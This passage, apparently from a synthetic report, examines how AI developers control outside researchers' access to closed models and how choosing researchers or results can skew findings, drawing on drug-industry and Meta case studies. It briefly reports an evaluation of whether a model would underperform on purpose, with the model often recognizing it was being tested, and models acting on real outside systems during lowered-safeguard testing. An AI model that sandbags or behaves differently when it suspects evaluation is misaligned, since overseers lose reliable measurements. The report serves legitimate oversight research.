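# Developer-controlled researcher access and the suppression of critical AI research

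## How outside researchers get access to closed AI models

The best-known AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed, which means their developers do not publish the weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a host the developer has licensed. Outside researchers, such as a university lab testing for racial bias or a nonprofit checking whether a model will help with weapons, therefore need an account, which the developer or host can refuse or close.

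If a model's weights are published, a researcher can download it, run it in the lab and attack it without asking anyone. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by 23 researchers for protecting outside testers, gave this freedom as the reason so much testing had concentrated on Meta's Llama models. Licenses can still impose restrictions. Llama 2's license, for example, ended for anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. But results about Llama do not automatically carry over to ChatGPT, and researchers would rather test the products that millions of people already use. Those products are also harder to observe than search engines, which need no account, or social media, where many posts are public, because a chatbot's answer appears only to the person who asked.

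### Levels of access

How much access a study needs varies greatly by field, as researchers reported in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*. Roughly in order of depth, the levels are these:

| Level | What the researcher gets | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The product as the public sees it, hidden instructions and filters included | Does the chatbot ever give dangerous advice? |
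| Programming interface (API) | Automated queries to a named version of the model | How often does it do so, and to which users? |
| Subsidized credits | The same interface at lower cost | Does the pattern hold over a very large sample? |
| Deeper access | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, raw reasoning text | How close did the model come to a different answer? Did it suspect a test? |
| Access before release | An unreleased version, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Is the model safe to release? |
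| Work inside the company | Internal records, logs and staff | Did the developer follow its own procedures? |

A researcher with an ordinary account can prove that a model can do a particular thing, because one transcript is enough. Claims about how a model generally behaves are harder to support. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, judged that closed models can support such claims "only in principle", largely because the models keep changing. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers changed by as much as 60%, and nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison because both versions are gone. Researchers also may not know what they have tested, because when a chatbot declines a request, they can't tell from outside whether the model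 refused or a separate filter blocked it.

Through the API, a researcher can choose a dated version of a model and ask it the same question thousands of times, but only until the developer retires that version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. On June 11, 2026, it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on December 11. A study that takes a year to get through peer review can easily be published after the model it tested is gone.

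*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programs in September 2026 and found that eight provided credits or seats on a paid plan. Credits change who can afford to do the research, but they don't change what researchers can observe about a model.

Any further access, such as to token probabilities or fine-tuning, has to come from the developer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities show how close it came to writing something else. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because its stated confidence may not match the probabilities. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the researcher's own data. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier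 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), it can bring out harmful behavior that ordinary prompting misses, and so gives a better estimate of the worst a model could do.

Token probabilities and fine-tuning have both become harder to get. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why token probabilities had vanished and was told that models in the 3.X series no longer return them and that this was intended. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, discuss an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) listed fine-tuning as available through many developers' APIs, but OpenAI closed its self-serve version to new organizations in May 2026,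 and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Even when closed models did allow fine-tuning, it was limited. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals predominantly require the weights.

Raw reasoning text, the working that current models write out before they answer, best shows what deeper access can reveal. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that users see at most a summary written by a different model, and that this is to prevent misuse. OpenAI does not return the raw text through its API either. Selected evaluators do get it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) names two, METR and Apollo Research, which have used such access since GPT-5. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when given reason to think that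 a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model recognized an alignment test. A researcher using the ordinary API would have seen the correct answers but not that reasoning.

Outside evaluators who get access before a model's release also face time pressure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious problems but cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. To answer questions about the company rather than its model, evaluators need documents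 and logs, which a few evaluators embedded at developers have recently been able to read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access in general as still "dependent on developer discretion".

The discretion seems to matter more than it did in 2024. The levels open to any paying customer have become shallower at two of the largest developers, while the deeper ones go to evaluators whom the developer picks. (The evidence on token probabilities comes from forum posts, so the picture may be patchier than that.)

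### Four decisions and one study

The developer decides at four points: whom to admit, on what conditions, whether access continues, and what the researcher may publish.

Suppose a clinical psychologist wants to know whether a popular chatbot will help a teenager hide an eating disorder over a long conversation. She can open an ordinary account, pose as a teenager, and perhaps get a transcript of the chatbot doing so. To learn how often it happens, she needs thousands of simulated conversations, which she can't afford, so she applies to the developer's researcher access program. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that selecting applicants takes substantial vetting, and that selecting them by priority field can overlook contributions nobody foresaw. If the program asks for work on cyberattacks and deception, it may reject her because eating disorders don't clearly fit. Longpre and colleagues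 report that applicants without connections may also get no reply.

Receiving credits does not by itself exempt a researcher from the developer's usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses and is binding under the terms of service. Usage policies generally forbid prompts that draw out undesirable content, including much that is legal. Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws, normally depends on such prompts, even when the researcher intends to report what she finds and no real users are involved. The developer can exempt her account from the policy, exempt it for some topics, or provide the credits without mentioning an exemption. She needs further permission to have the filters switched off, which would help her tell whether the model or the filter is at fault. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external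 testing* (2025) describes the company's default as access to public or production-ready models, with deeper access where an evaluation requires it.

A researcher may lose access halfway through a study, leaving her with half a dataset. The developer may suspend her account after an automated system flags her prompts about self-harm. Her credits may run out on a date she could not have looked up, since six of the ten programs Lavinda examined did not state how long access lasts. The model may also reach its retirement date. Of these, only the suspension involves any judgment about her.

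A developer usually has little contractual control over what a researcher publishes after testing a public product on her own account. It has more control when researchers test a model before release. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with pre-release assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements and must get written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet public, though one excerpt exempts academic findings that come from the generally available version. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy and that no payment depends on the results. It lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that were published after review. The approval requirement has therefore not blocked all publication, but it means that the researchers with the most access need permission to publish.

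### Why developers want control

Developers have a serious case, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sets out well in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on how member firms use outside assessors. The report covers invited safety assessments rather than academics' requests for credits, but much of its reasoning applies to those requests too.

Giving outside researchers access creates a risk of misuse. A red teamer and a terrorist can ask how to culture a pathogen in the same words, and the developer has to respond before knowing which one is asking. Deeper access increases the risk. Evaluators often want a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, and it would help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack just as readily. An honest evaluator's notes on which bypasses work would also help attackers if they leaked. Accidents can happen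 even when evaluators mean well. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted on real outside systems during two testing partners' evaluations with lowered safeguards.

Outside access could also expose model weights and trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that access to a model's internals may go some way toward exposing the weights themselves. At an October 2024 workshop that Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, helped convene, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that steal parts of a commercial language model. Security is therefore a plausible motive for the withdrawal of token probabilities, although neither forum thread states one. Evaluators who work for several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum's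 answer is to provide "only the minimum information necessary", to protect training data and weights, and to have assessors show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it.

Researcher access can also affect users' privacy. Chatbot logs contain people's private conversations, and some of Carlini's attacks extracted personal information from a model's training data. Longpre and colleagues want much wider access, but their proposed rules would require a researcher who accidentally finds such data to stop, report it and delete every copy.

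Finally, outside testing takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set up access, monitor it and answer questions. A long evaluation can also delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do this work well, and that few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and expert in a field such as biosecurity. At the Princeton workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust on which subjects. Without one, a busy team will tend to go back to evaluators it has already used.

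These are strong reasons to limit deep access but much weaker reasons to limit shallow access. Security does not explain why an applicant for ordinary API credits never gets an answer, though limited staff time might. Confidentiality justifies removing a trade secret from a report, but not softening its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements could address most of the security risk even of deeper access, though they concede that some privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large computations. A harder problem is that the company being tested decides which times and depths of access are, in the Forum's words, "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It could set the same limits and give the same reasons whether it was being careful or hiding something.

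### Refusal, favoritism and fear

Complaints about developer control often run together three things that need different evidence.

A company may deliberately reject a researcher's application because her last paper embarrassed it. Showing this requires evidence of motive, and if the program gives no reasons for its rejections, outsiders can't tell whether the company was retaliating or just had too many applications to handle.

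A company may also favor people it knows without being hostile to others. For example, it might give credits to a lab whose former student now works on its safety team. Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get into its programs, though they suggest that backlogs and thin staffing may explain part of the problem. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which they call an imperfect sample. Such favoritism can still create a selection effect that distorts the findings as a whole, even if no individual result is false.

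Researchers may also avoid a study because they fear losing access. A psychologist, for example, might read the usage policy, remember that the rest of her lab's work depends on the same account, and study something milder. Longpre and colleagues describe several forms of this chilling effect: people wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, pick less offensive attacks to test, or share results only with close contacts. The company has turned nobody down and may not know that the study was ever possible. A promise not to retaliate might reassure the psychologist if she believed it, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose request is still pending.

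## How choosing the researchers changes what is found

Suppose the psychologist is right to suspect that, over a long conversation, the chatbot will help a teenager hide an eating disorder. A hundred researchers apply to test it, and the developer has places for 20. All hundred are equally careful, and none would misreport a result. Each of the 50 who test with short exchanges has a 0.2 probability of finding this flaw, and each of the 50 who simulate long conversations has a 0.6 probability.

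If the developer admits ten researchers from each half, the expected number who report the flaw is 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8. If it admits 18 who use short exchanges and only two who simulate long conversations, the expected number drops to 18 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.8. Nobody publishes anything false in either case, because a researcher who finds nothing reports only that her tests turned up no flaw.

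| Admitted, short exchanges | Admitted, long conversations | Expected reports of the flaw | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 2 | 18 | 11.2 | 56% |

The developer may not have intended the lopsided mix. Long simulations use more credits, and a request to pose as a teenager several thousand times may alarm a busy reviewer. Favoring applicants with the most publications could have the same effect if short tests are quicker to write up.

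A reader who doesn't know how the researchers were chosen sees 20 careful studies, five of which found the flaw. She will probably conclude that a careful researcher has about a one-in-four chance of finding it, when the average across all the applicants is 40%. She may also decide that the flaw is minor. Suppose she is comparing a serious flaw, which the average researcher finds 40% of the time, with a minor one found 20% of the time. Eight reports out of 20 would favor the serious flaw by about 8 to 1, but five favor the minor flaw by more than 2 to 1. If she knew that 18 of the 20 studies had used short exchanges, she would see that five reports are about what a serious flaw should produce.

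With 20 places, somebody will almost certainly find the flaw even under the lopsided admissions. A smaller program is more likely to miss it. If the developer invites three evaluators who all use short exchanges, there is a 51% chance that none of them finds the flaw, compared with 6% for three who simulate long conversations. These figures assume that the evaluators succeed or fail independently. People who share a method usually share its blind spots, so the real chance that all three miss the flaw is probably higher.

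### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can change what a whole field finds by choosing which researchers to fund. The company looks for researchers whose existing methods favor its product, funds them and otherwise leaves them alone. The paper's main example is a class of heart drugs.

In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, came before most heart attacks, and they had drugs that could suppress it. Bernard Lown of Harvard suggested in 1979 that suppressing arrhythmias might prevent heart attacks but warned that the drugs could also make things worse, so his group measured whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the heartbeat became regular. This was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care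 about. It took days or weeks, whereas counting deaths took years and cost far more.

The drug companies went to Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organized a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should judge the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. A speaker there called measuring the prevention of cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". The companies canceled Winkle's contracts after he identified a potential for deadly side effects and began much more rigorous studies. Researchers who kept to the industry-friendly view published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Eventually, researchers without industry funding also used the surrogate endpoint.

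The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1989, finally counted deaths. After ten months, 7.7% of the patients taking either of two anti-arrhythmic drugs had died, compared with 3% of those taking a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that this class of drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

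Money could still have changed people's minds without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it can't. Twenty simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of the option she thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with to update her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence.

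The researchers use different methods, each of which shifts the success rates they measure up or down by a random amount, so some methods make the drug look better than no drug. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher is proportional to the number of trials she runs. The company's only power is to pay for extra trials by any researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate more than a set margin (0.03 in the main runs) above the true one.

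A funded researcher produces more data for her colleagues to learn from, and she also trains more newcomers. If she runs 75 trials a round and the company pays for another 100, she is 2.3 times as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs only 75.

Even small amounts of funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and larger amounts made it less likely still. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method. A wide enough spread of methods could also lead the group to the wrong conclusion, even without funding.

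Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder to their model, based on the US National Science Foundation. If the funder supported the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse, because the company's money had helped make them productive. It reduced the bias only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for. A grant committee in AI could make the same mistake by rewarding researchers whose publication lists are long because a developer gave them access.

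### Choosing which results to share

A company can also mislead people without influencing who does the research. In 1954 the US tobacco industry sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers that highlighted research favorable to smoking and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modeled this tactic, which they call selective sharing, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

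In their model, scientists compare a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers do no research. They start out skeptical of the new option and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the new option look worse than the familiar one.

Honest research produces many misleading results by chance. If the new option works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies will record fewer than five successes. If twenty scientists each run one such study per round, about five will get genuine but misleading results that the propagandist can circulate. Weatherall and colleagues found that, under many conditions, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

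In this model, scientists and a propagandist are in a tug of war over a policy maker's belief in the better option. On average, that belief changes each round according to B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t), where Y_S is the scientists' pull, which is always greater than 1, and Y_P is the propagandist's pull, which is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, the belief declines, and a longer scientific debate gives the propagandist more time to weaken it.

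Larger studies weaken the propagandist, since fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 trials would support the wrong conclusion. But adding scientists can help the propagandist if policy makers still listen to the same number of them. Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the favorable ones. This worked best when the propagandist split the work into tiny studies, but sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it was cheaper and harder to detect.

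Picking results for innocent reasons can have a similar effect. When a journalist in the model shared one result for each side to be fair, the policy makers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly. An AI developer that lists outside research on its website also has to pick, and readers can't tell from the list what the developer left out.

The two tactics also reinforce each other. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His work helped the industry by giving people another cause of the disease to talk about.

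### How far the models apply to AI

Neither model estimates how often any of this has happened in AI research, and some of their assumptions fit AI badly.

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the drug company always gains when its drug looks effective. An AI developer's interests may be more mixed, because a flaw that a tester finds before release is usually cheaper to fix than one that customers find later. The developer's safety team may therefore choose the people who are best at breaking models, as in the last row of the table, where the flaw looks easier to find than it would be for the average applicant. This incentive should be strongest when the developer sees the results first and can keep them private. It is weaker for research on a released product, where the developer may first learn of a flaw from a newspaper.

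The timescales also differ. Industrial selection of the kind Holman and Bruner modeled works partly through generations of trainees, while AI access programs are only a few years old and developers retire models within a year or two. In the 20-place example, though, the mix of methods matters from the first round of admissions.

Both models probably understate an AI developer's influence in this respect, because a developer can withhold access, while the company in the models can't stop anyone from doing research. Selection should matter less for tests that need only an ordinary account than for questions that require token probabilities, fine-tuning or an unreleased model.

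The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model relies on small studies that give misleading results by chance. A researcher with API access can run thousands of prompts, which makes such results less likely. But more prompts don't help with differences between methods. A researcher who sends 10,000 short messages to the chatbot in the example will still learn little about long conversations.

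### Measured effects of industry ties

The best measurements come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined comparisons between drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer and studies with other funding. According to posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, the risk ratio for favorable efficacy results was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

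Sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their own results. The risk ratio for agreement was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), based on only six papers. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias in a trial could not explain the industry effect.

Besides choosing the researchers, a drug trial's sponsor may design the trial, pick the comparison treatment, hold the data, and fund mainly trials of drugs that already look promising. The ratio of 1.27 reflects all of these together. A developer that only gives a university lab some API credits would probably have less influence.

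The most detailed count of industry ties in technology research covers social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. It counted a tie if an author had worked for or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or collaborated with their employees, within the journal's own time limit for competing interests (three to five years). It found ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20%.

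Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up each author's years of industry funding and collaboration, counting each company separately, and found that the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

Papers with industry ties were also overrepresented in research on why users share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves spread content. This pattern could have arisen because companies preferred research on users' behavior to research on the product's design, or because researchers who already studied users were more interested in working with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the topics or the ties came first, or whether the ties made researchers famous or fame attracted the ties. They compared broad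 topics and did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

They also estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors or reviewers. This figure is less certain, because it uses 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named to estimate ties among the anonymous ones. Their definition of a tie is also broad, since a grant from Google counts even if the paper is about Facebook. But they probably missed many ties, because public records revealed only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding.

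Industry ties can also do a lot of good. Holman notes in *What, Me Worry?* that scholars of research policy generally find partnerships between companies and academics beneficial, while almost all philosophers of science find them harmful. He thinks each field's view is incomplete. The best-documented collaboration between a technology company and outside researchers supports both views.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

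In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics to study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Together they planned 17 papers. The academics could not have run the study's experiments on their own, because only Meta could change what people saw in their feeds.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two academic leaders of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership already had ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier project through which Meta shared data with academics. The partnership's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, watched more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*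 (Hendrix, 2023), he said that one could argue Meta had vetted these people in advance, but that some of them were longtime critics of the company.

The academics negotiated the final say over study design, the interpretation of results and the wording of the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta could still object on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Meta's power more broadly, as approval over every experimental design. The academics never held the raw data about individual users.

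Wagner concluded that the studies were "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but that the project should not be a model for others. Meta mostly kept its promises, according to an article on the University of Wisconsin-Madison website. Wagner objected because the project had been "independence by permission", with the academics' independence depending on Meta's agreement throughout.

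Wagner gave Hendrix an example. The academics working on one paper wanted data about who was connected to whom, and Meta didn't provide it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them said the data would have been nice to have, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have provided it. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, so the academics had to know what to ask for.

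Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the papers on the experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There was an innocent reason for this, since experiments were the quickest to analyze and the most likely to get into a top journal, and the academics agreed. But when the first four papers came out in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for political polarization. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone did not cause polarization. Wagner and *Science* both thought his statement went too far.

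One of the four papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), became the subject of a longer dispute. It compared Facebook's and Instagram's usual algorithmic feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The algorithm therefore seemed to protect people from misinformation.

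Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. To limit false claims of voter fraud around the election, Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, which the paper reporting the experiment did not mention. Using a separate dataset that Meta had released to researchers, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources made up a smaller share of the news people viewed from election day, November 3, until March 8, 2021, a period that includes 51 of the experiment's 91 days. That share fell by about 24%.

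The two percentages can't be subtracted because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. If the definitions had matched, and the measures had lowered the share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and only in the algorithm's feed, the 40.9% gap would have been about 22% without them. The measures probably account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent benefit, but this rough calculation doesn't suggest that they account for all of it.

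Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported the replies. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly, but said the research team had not discussed them much. The original authors stood by their conclusions. They said they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, that readers should not assume the results hold for other periods, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. The article also notes that Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication, although 12 of the paper's authors worked at the company.

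In a 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures "secret", which is hard to reconcile with the public announcement. The more serious problem is that readers of the original paper did not learn that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures to influence the results, and it had another, obvious reason to introduce them.

The case is weak evidence that choosing friendly researchers changed the findings, because some of the academics were critics and Wagner judged their work trustworthy. It is much stronger evidence that a company can shape findings through the data it provides, the order in which papers appear and the product it lets researchers test. An AI developer could similarly affect an outside study by changing a chatbot's filters halfway through.

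### Do sound methods solve the problem?

Some scientists think the choice of researchers shouldn't matter, because a sound method should give the same answer whoever uses it. They think readers should judge the study rather than the person. Holman and Bruner quote three defenders of industry research, who call it "completely irrational" to distrust company scientists when they trained at the same universities as everyone else.

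Choosing the researchers does not change the expected findings when they all use the same method. If every researcher in the opening example had a 0.6 probability of finding the flaw, the expected number of reports would be 12 whichever 20 the developer admitted. Holman and Bruner's simulation had the same result, because when every researcher used the same method, the company had no differences in method to select for.

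AI evaluators' methods don't agree to that extent. Charnock and colleagues noted that prompting can miss what fine-tuning brings out, but a reviewer who checked a prompting study line by line would find no error. The heart-drug researchers also accurately measured what they set out to measure. Reviewers check whether a study answers its question properly, but industrial selection changes which questions researchers ask and which methods they use.

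Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, stops them from changing the question afterward to suit the result. The Meta feed experiment was preregistered, but Meta had no obligation to register changes to its algorithm.

In a later project, Meta agreed to give four selected labs data about teenagers' use of Instagram, and the journals involved would commit to publishing the results whatever they were. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that the labs are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw. Yet Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Without data about content, the four labs can't find a harm that depends on it, however good their statistics are.

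Even standard choices within a study can change its conclusion. In another of the 2020 experiments, people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump slightly less often. The result was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes (p = 0.015), but not afterward (p = 0.076). The correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that an earlier Meta study accepted anything below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved well-being. By that standard, even the corrected Trump result would have counted as an effect. The two studies were about different things and appeared more than a decade apart, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but it does show that two defensible rules can give opposite answers and that it matters who picks the rule.

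Good methods still help. Large studies give a propagandist less material. Researchers can also run their tests on a model with a deliberately planted flaw and publish how often they find it. If short exchanges caught the flaw only 20% of the time, a reader who knew this would not be reassured by a low count of flaws. Disclosing a tie to the developer is less useful. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the researcher Sunita Sah said that people often ignore a disclosure, or discount the findings by very different amounts, because they don't know what to do with it.

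To correct for the selection in the opening example, a reader would need to know which methods the 20 admitted researchers used. To find out whether the developer's choices caused the imbalance, she would also need to know what the other 80 proposed. A public access register could provide those proposals.

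## Researcher access programs run by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic tell applicants a good deal about how they choose researchers, which gives outsiders some idea of which studies the companies accept. Both run several programs. Some provide free credits or subscriptions, and others loosen a model's safeguards for people who have proved who they are and what they do.

### Free credits and subscriptions

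OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits to researchers at universities or other research organizations, and to nonprofits that do research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The credits can be used only on publicly available models and expire after 12 months. OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with little money or institutional backing.

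OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists eight areas of interest, including human-AI interaction, the impact of AI on different groups of people, and misuse. On misuse, OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse systems like its own API. OpenAI's application portal has a somewhat different list, which adds interpretability and robustness, and also welcomes proposals on other questions. Neither list discourages critical work.

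OpenAI checks whether a proposal is relevant and matches the program's priorities, and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and expects successful applicants to receive their credits about four to six weeks after the review ends. If the psychologist just missed the March review, she could wait more than four months for credits. If, on the day she applied, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire the model she wanted to study, she might have less than two months to run her thousands of conversations. She would have to follow the usage policy throughout. OpenAI says it will email applicants after the review, but it doesn't promise to explain rejections.

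Anthropic's AI for Science program is more generous, but it is meant for using Claude to do science rather than for studying Claude's flaws. Anthropic offers researchers at universities and nonprofits up to $20,000 in API credits for six months, and reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It judges them on scientific merit (including the team's credentials), potential impact, biosecurity and technical feasibility, which it defines as "value of our model as applied to your use case". That test is sensible for a program meant to speed up drug discovery, but a proposal to show that Claude gives dangerous advice would struggle to pass it. Research from the program will therefore tend to show Claude being useful.

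Under Anthropic's official rules, last updated on August 25, 2026, the company chooses the winners "in its sole discretion" and its decisions are "final and binding in all respects". Anthropic also promises an "objective evaluation" and says the highest-scoring applications will receive credits, but the rules don't require anyone outside the company to check the scores. Anthropic's employees, their immediate families and household members can't receive credits. This prevents the most blatant favoritism, although an Anthropic researcher's former student or coauthor can still apply. Winners allow Anthropic to use their names and photographs in its advertising, which someone planning to criticize the company might not want.

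Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has offered free API credits, but no unreleased models, for research on AI safety and alignment. In 2024, Anthropic asked alignment researchers who wanted access for their institution and role, links to their most relevant alignment research, any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles, and two or three sentences about their plans. It said it would reply within a few business days. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had programs providing free credits to "researchers advancing AI research", but did not name the programs.

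The 2024 version was quick and easy to apply to, but it gave reviewers three sentences about the study and several links about the applicant, so they would mostly be judging the applicant. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, rewarding researchers for past productivity made an existing bias worse.

Both companies also offer subscriptions. In 2026, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists the eligible fields as biology, chemistry, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics. The list omits psychology, sociology and law, whose researchers might be the first to notice some kinds of harm to users. OpenAI adds that meeting the criteria "does not guarantee approval".

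OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange could give researchers usage data that credits can't buy. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, explain why it suits the exchange, and say whether they need data on how people use ChatGPT or other OpenAI products. Outsiders can't get most of this information any other way. As in Meta's election studies, however, the company holds the data and approves its use.

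In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared researcher access at seven companies. They counted OpenAI as having a researcher access program, and also Meta, because it had published Llama 2's weights. They gave Anthropic partial credit for a limited early access program and gave Google, Inflection and Midjourney none. The paper is inconsistent about Cohere, which has a program in the main table but not in the appendix.

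Longpre and colleagues also checked whether researchers could see anything beyond a model's final outputs. Only Meta and OpenAI allowed this, and OpenAI provided only the scores of the five most likely next tokens. These results are more than two and a half years old, and forum users report that OpenAI's reasoning models no longer return token probabilities.

### Identity checks for cybersecurity and biology

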